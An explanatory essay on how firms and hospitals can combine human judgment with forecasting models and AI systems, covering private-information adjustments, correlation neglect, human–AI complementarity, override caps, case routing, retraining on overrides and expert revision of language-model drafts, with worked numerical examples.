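Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease is a good reason to separate them, because a formula using the pathologists' ratings of nine features predicted survival better than their overall ratings of severity did. As an extreme example, suppose survival depends only on the difference between two features, which vary equally and independently, and a pathologist judges severity by adding them up. The overall rating then has zero correlation with survival, although the two feature ratings together predict it perfectly.

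Einhorn's pathologists could also see things on the slides that the nine ratings left out, but the formula still did better than they did. Dawes and colleagues admit that the line between observing and weighing is blurred, since rating a slide's general appearance could count as either. A hospital can add the general impression to the formula as a tenth input and estimate its weight from past cases, without settling which it is.

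The rule that follows is to ask people for the fact and let a model weigh it. A soup planner would enter the dates of a promotion, and the model would estimate the effect from earlier promotions. This works only if there have been some. For the first promotion, the planner's estimate is all the firm has, and later it can blend the two:

effect = (n × average effect of past promotions + k × planner's estimate) / (n + k).

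Here n is the number of past promotions, and k is the number of promotions that would be as good a guide as the planner's estimate. Suppose k is 1, the planner expects 40 extra cases, and past promotions have averaged 24. After three promotions the blended estimate is 28, and after fifteen it is 25. A strike that happens once in ten years leaves too few past cases to average, so the firm will keep relying on the planner's estimate of its effect.

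### Asking only for the private part

If the firm does need a number from the planner, it can choose which number to ask for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two numbers that a person can give an algorithm as input. One is a direct forecast. The other is a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the person has.

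A direct forecast mixes the planner's news with the planner's own reading of the sales history, which the model can read more consistently. Suppose the model reads the history perfectly, and facts known only to the planner account for a variance of 100 in sales. Let p be the variance of the planner's random errors in reading the history, and q the variance of the errors in judging the private facts. If the firm applies the best share of each answer, the squared error left over from the original 100 is

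- 100 − 100² / (100 + p + q) after a direct forecast
- 100 − 100² / (100 + q) after a private information adjustment.

| Error in reading the history (p) | Error in judging private facts (q) | Left after a direct forecast | Left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 25 | 69 | 20 |
| 75 | 100 | 64 | 50 |

The table follows the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues prove for their own models. The choice of question makes no difference for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people use the shared data less consistently, and shrinks as they use their private facts less consistently. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes how the method can improve predictions of how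 long surgery will take.

People can answer the second question well only if they know what the model already uses. Otherwise they may adjust for a fact the forecast already reflects. The form should therefore list the model's inputs, and the adjustment box should start at zero.

### Fixed weights

People who revise a model's forecast often settle somewhere between its figure and their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one version of this naïve advice-weighting:

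final forecast = m + w × (own forecast − m),

with the same w every time, whether or not the person has valuable private information. Suppose half of all months have a promotion, which the planner knows about and the model does not. In the other months the planner has no news and simply tends to guess high.

| | Promotion month | Ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 140 | 120 |
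| Halfway between them | 120 | 110 |
| Sales | 140 | 100 |

The planner stays too close to the model in promotion months, when there is news, and strays too far from it in ordinary months, when there is none. No fixed weight corrects both errors. A weight of 0.8 minimizes squared error, but it still leaves the forecast 8 cases too low in promotion months and 16 too high in ordinary ones. A firm that estimated a single slope from these records would replace the planner's fixed weight with a better fixed weight. Adding 40 cases in promotion months and none in ordinary months would remove the error.

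In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a fixed weight, which raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced error by 25 percent. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced error by 34 percent. Planners who have used one model for years may already know what it misses, so these remedies might help them less.

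### Counting the same evidence twice

A model's output often rests partly on facts the person has already considered. Suppose a patient's chance of a disease is 10 percent before any tests, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test multiplies the odds by 6. The doctor has the blood test and an examination that doubles the odds. An AI system has the same blood test and a medical history that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Counting each piece of evidence once gives odds of (1/9) × 6 × 2 × 1.5 = 2, or a 67 percent chance. A doctor who treats the system's opinion as independent counts the blood test twice and gets odds of 12, or 92 percent.

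Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and work out when it makes an AI system harmful. In their model, the person and the system each use some of the sources in a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the system's information that the person already has. A simplified version reproduces one of their main results. Each source gives the truth plus an unrelated error of the same size. The person has 12 sources, which include three-quarters of the system's sources. Squared errors in the table are scaled so that the person's is 100.

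| System's sources | Shared with the person | System alone | Person who counts shared sources twice | Person who counts them once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 300 | 103 | 92 |
| 12 | 9 | 100 | 88 | 80 |
| 16 | 12 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

The weak system makes the person slightly worse, even though it has a source the person lacks. The person and the middling system do better together than either does alone. The strong system should work without the person, who has no source that it lacks and only distorts its answer. Amin and colleagues find that when the sources overlap less, the weak system no longer makes the person worse, and that when they overlap very heavily, giving the person the system's advice is never worthwhile.

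They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as a system improves, if the system draws on a fixed pool of sources. If people go on ignoring the overlap, a good enough system will eventually do better alone. That result depends on people never learning to account for the overlap, and on the pool staying fixed. A doctor who starts asking patients something new is using a source outside the pool.

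Professional radiologists also made this mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI system lacked did. According to the 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the potential of the AI predictions was wasted because radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two.

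These errors can cancel out. In the blood-test example, the doctor should multiply the odds by only 1.5 in response to the system's output, although its evidence alone would justify multiplying them by 9. A doctor who habitually discounts AI advice that heavily will be right by accident here, but will lose nearly all the value of the advice when the system uses different evidence. The average effect may therefore be zero even when the predictions helped some patients and harmed others.

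Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI system, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The radiologists did improve when they had facts the system lacked, so the experiment is mainly evidence against asking them to combine the AI's output with their own judgment, although the blog's title makes it sound like a case against using both.

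### Teams compared with their better half

The radiologists' results are fairly typical. According to *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) also cites the meta-analysis as evidence that teams can outperform people working alone.

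Both can be true because complementarity is a demanding standard. It requires

team's loss < the smaller of (person's loss, AI system's loss).

If a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, a model 90 percent, and the doctor with the model 88 percent, the model has helped the doctor a great deal, but the hospital would still do better to use the model alone. The team's lower accuracy doesn't show that the doctor had nothing to add, since a team can also do worse than the model by combining good information badly.

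Ferrario and colleagues object that the standard doesn't account for the size of a gain or the resources it requires. If ten extra minutes per patient produce one more correct diagnosis per 1,000 patients, the hospital spends about 167 hours of work on each additional correct diagnosis. The team can also do worse for one group of patients even when its overall result is good.

Another obstacle is that people often don't know how good a new source of advice is. Byun and Wilder consider a forecaster who knows their own record but can assume only a minimum level of skill in an AI system. The same algebra applies to a firm that knows its model's record and has just hired a planner. Let N be the share of the variation in the familiar source's predictions that is noise, and δ the smallest covariance the firm will assume between the new source's predictions and the outcome. Let γ be the largest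 plausible covariance between the two sources' errors. The firm can guarantee an improvement by giving the new source some weight only if

γ < δN,

and the largest reduction in squared error it can guarantee is (δN − γ)² divided by the variance of the new source's predictions.

For example, if N = 0.5, δ = 0.2, and the outcome and the new source's predictions each have a variance of 1, then the familiar source alone has a squared error of 0.5.

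| Largest covariance between errors (γ) | Guaranteed reduction | Share of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.040 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.010 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 or more | none | 0% |

A firm with a long record of both sources doesn't need this guarantee, because it can measure the relation directly and use whatever the second source adds. Logging every forecast is therefore worthwhile even in the years before the log is long enough to analyse.

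Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of large language models on benchmarks from forecasting and social science. The errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Language models learn largely from human writing, so shared mistakes are not very surprising.

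### Shares and limits

Once the firm has measured what share of a typical adjustment corrects the model's error, it can apply only that share of each new adjustment. If the share is 0.4, the model forecasts 100 and the planner enters 130, the firm uses 112. But a planner who knows about the scaling and wants a final forecast of 130 can enter 175, and the share measured on last year's adjustments then no longer fits. The firm can discourage this by judging planners on the figures they enter, before scaling, so that exaggeration damages their record. It also needs to measure the share again from time to time.

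A different approach is to let people overrule the model only when its output falls outside limits they set beforehand. Chen and colleagues give the example of a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager has set a cap of $5.00, because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The station therefore charges $5.00, and it follows the software whenever the recommendation is below that. In general,

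final decision = the smaller of (algorithm's decision, person's cap).

Chen and colleagues prove that such a cap usually has no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's knowledge does not. This is because a cap above the best price has less and less effect as the algorithm approaches that price, while a cap below it keeps blocking good decisions.

They identify three situations in which the cap can still help, however much data there is. The algorithm may leave out competitors' prices. It may be built on the wrong relation between price and demand, an error that would not mislead a manager who just remembers which price earned most. Or the data may contain errors. Their detailed conditions are for linear regression, so a firm with another kind of algorithm should test its limits on past decisions.

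For instance, suppose the soup firm's model occasionally forecasts 300 cases, and the firm caps forecasts at 200. Some of these forecasts come from typing errors in the sales records, and the firm then sells 120. The others are correct warnings of high demand, and the firm sells 280. The cap cuts the squared error by 26,000 in the first case and raises it by 6,000 in the second. It therefore lowers the average squared error if typing errors cause more than about 19 percent of the forecasts it affects.

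### Reasons entered in advance

The software can also require a reason before it accepts a change, and lock the entry before sales come in. The planners in the four-company study kept notes that were too haphazard to use, so a short list of reasons with one line for details will probably work better than an empty box. The firm can then estimate a separate slope for each reason, as in this invented example.

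| Reason entered | Cases | Slope | Standard error | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has confirmed a promotion | 120 | 0.8 | 0.09 | Applies 80% and adds promotions to the model |
| A customer is closing shops | 15 | 0.9 | 0.26 | Accepts it for now and keeps counting |
| The sales director has set a target | 90 | 0.0 | 0.11 | Leaves it out of the forecast |
| "Demand feels strong" | 200 | 0.1 | 0.07 | Leaves it out of the forecast |

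If all these adjustments vary by similar amounts, the overall slope is about 0.3. A firm that applied 30 percent of every adjustment would discard most of what its planners know about promotions and keep some of their hunches. Each standard error here is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, assuming that adjustments vary about as much as the errors that remain after them. Fifteen cases are too few to tell an excellent reason for adjusting from a mediocre one.

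Planners will soon learn which reasons the firm accepts and may start describing hunches as promotions. Asking them to attach the buyer's email about the promotion makes that harder. The email also gives the firm a dated record of the promotion, which the model can use next time.

### Sending cases to people

People's time is expensive, so a firm may prefer to show them only some cases. The best policy that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found for fact-checking lets the AI system decide the claims it is confident about and sends the rest to people, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the claims this way. People responded too little to confident predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the system.

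The gain comes from each side being better at different cases, as with these invented figures for 1,000 claims.

| Claims | AI system right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| 700 on which the system is confident | 672 | 616 |
| 300 on which it is uncertain | 180 | 225 |
| All 1,000 | 852 | 841 |

Sending only the 300 uncertain claims to people gives 672 + 225 = 897 correct answers, for less than a third of the work of checking every claim. But the firm also has to measure how well people do on the uncertain claims. Some claims are hard for everyone, and if people got only 170 of the 300 right, the firm should leave those claims to the system too. Alternatively, it can consult people on the groups that Alur and colleagues identify, in which the available models can't tell cases apart but human judgment has been shown to predict outcomes.

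Amin and colleagues point out that the fact-checking study's method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI system's signal. This assumption usually fails when the person's evidence and the system's evidence overlap more than the truth alone would explain.

Sorting by confidence also misses broken-leg cases. The actuarial table gives a high probability that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema because it has no data on his leg, so a system that sends people only its uncertain cases would never send them this one. The firm can let staff flag any case in which they know a specific fact, and have them check a small random sample of the high-confidence cases. In the example, a 5 percent sample is 35 claims, which would expose a common problem but probably miss a rare one.

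### Retraining on overrides

If a model is trained on a log of overrides and each human decision is treated as the right answer, the model learns to predict what people will decide, including any habits that can be predicted from the recorded inputs.

Retraining a model on adjusted figures can go wrong even when the adjustments contain information the model lacks. The planner who double counted promotions entered 140 in the one month in four that had a promotion and left the model's 100 in the others, for an average of 110. The firm doesn't record promotions, so a model retrained on those figures can only learn the average.

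| | Original model | Retrained on the planner's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 110 |
| Mean squared error | 300 | 400 |
| Planner's average adjustment, if the final figures stay the same | +10 | 0 |

The new model is less accurate, but it agrees with the planner on average. A manager who judged quality by agreement would call this an improvement. The model also no longer reflects the news about promotions, because that news came from outside the records and averaged out to an extra 10 cases every month.

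The error can grow if a firm retrains its model on adjusted forecasts. If a planner adds 20 cases to whatever the model forecasts and the firm retrains each year, the forecast rises from a correct 100 to 120, then 140, then 160. A planner who always aims for 120 would stop adjusting after the first retraining, so the override rate would drop to zero while every forecast stayed 20 cases too high.

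Retraining on outcomes avoids this, because sales stay the standard for both the model and the planner.

| Use of the planner's figure in training | What the model learns | What later agreement means |
|---|---|---|
| As the answer to predict | The planner's average response to the recorded inputs | The model has copied the planner |
| As an input, with sales as the answer | How much the planner's figure helps to predict sales | Little by itself, so the firm checks sales |
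| Only to find missing facts, with sales as the answer | The effect of facts that the firm now records | The model may have learned what the planner knew |

If the new model uses the planner's figure as an input, the firm should collect that figure before showing the planner the model's forecast. Otherwise the planner will react to the forecast, and the relation the model learned from old figures may change.

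Outcomes aren't always available. A court that retrains its risk tool only on released defendants has the selective labels problem, and adding the judges' detentions as if they were recorded failures would train the tool to copy the judges' habits. Where outcomes never arrive, the firm may have to train its model to imitate people's judgments, as Goldberg did with his psychologists, and accept their biases. When a correction expresses an aim, however, what the person wants may be exactly what the model should learn.

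### When the model reads the notes

Models have lacked much of the information that planners and doctors add only because they couldn't read it. If a language model is given the transcript of the buyer's phone call, the promotion moves from U (information the model lacks) to X (the model's inputs).

COMPLLLM, the method of Guo and colleagues, searches text for facts that an existing recommendation missed. It uses the value of information from the umbrella example as a training target:

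1. A language model reads the documents and lists the findings in them, such as an enlarged outline of the heart in an X-ray report. Each becomes a yes/no signal.
2. A regression estimates how likely the outcome is, given the signals and the existing recommendation.
3. For each case, the method picks the smallest set of signals that most improves the best possible decision compared with using the recommendation alone. If nothing improves it by more than a set minimum, the answer is an empty list.
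4. The researchers train a language model to produce these sets. They then refine it with rewards for useful signals, and for staying silent when there is nothing to add. A signal that does not occur in the text earns nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested this method on a case with a known answer. They calculated an artificial heart diagnosis from labels on chest X-ray reports, and a recommendation that ignored two of those labels, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. A successful method should identify those two labels. They used 6,000 reports for training and 4,000 for the final test, and report that the method recovered the missing information. They also applied it to real heart diagnoses, online content moderation, and scientific reviews, where they used it to look for points in human reviews that were missing from a language model's review.

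The method can find only what step 1 lists, so it misses any remark that the first model doesn't extract as a finding. Step 3 uses the known outcome, so in a single case it may select a signal that pointed the right way by luck. Using thousands of cases reduces this problem more for common signals than for rare ones, and the researchers filter out the rarest. The method is therefore least likely to learn to use facts such as a nurse's unusual remark about one patient.

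The X-ray reports also show what people still need to do. A radiologist looked at each image and wrote down what was there, and the language model selected from those words. Einhorn divided the work in the same way, but with nine ratings instead of written notes. If a hospital stopped asking for reports because its model used them so well, the model would no longer have the text it relies on. Someone also has to examine the patient, ask an unexpected question or decide to ring the buyer.

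An audit of human contributions is out of date once the model gains a new source of information. The firm should repeat the audit with that source included, and look separately at facts that nobody has written down and facts that arrived after the model ran.

### Revising a language model's answer

Language models now draft many answers that experts used to write, and the experts revise them. To find out whether the revisions help, a firm needs to grade the draft, the revised version and an answer the expert wrote without seeing a draft. The graders should not know which is which. Comparing only the revised answer with the expert's unaided one would credit the expert with everything the draft got right.

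Suppose a share c of the drafts are correct. The expert repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − c)r − cs,

which is positive only if r/s is greater than c/(1 − c). The table applies this to 1,000 answers from an expert who repairs 30 percent of wrong drafts and spoils 4 percent of right ones.

| Correct drafts | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
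|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 24 | +96 |
| 800 | 60 | 32 | +28 |
| 900 | 30 | 36 | −6 |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. As the drafts improve, the expert has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. A trial with last year's model can therefore overstate the value of revising this year's drafts. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower r.

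An expert may do better with a list of what the draft left out than with a request to improve it. To test signals of this kind, Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered study of people making content moderation decisions, interviewed a cardiologist and an internist about signals from X-ray reports, and gave signals from paper reviews to another language model. They report that the signals improved the decisions of both people and language models in controlled studies. The two medical interviews can show whether the signals made sense to the doctors, but not whether patients would get better diagnoses.
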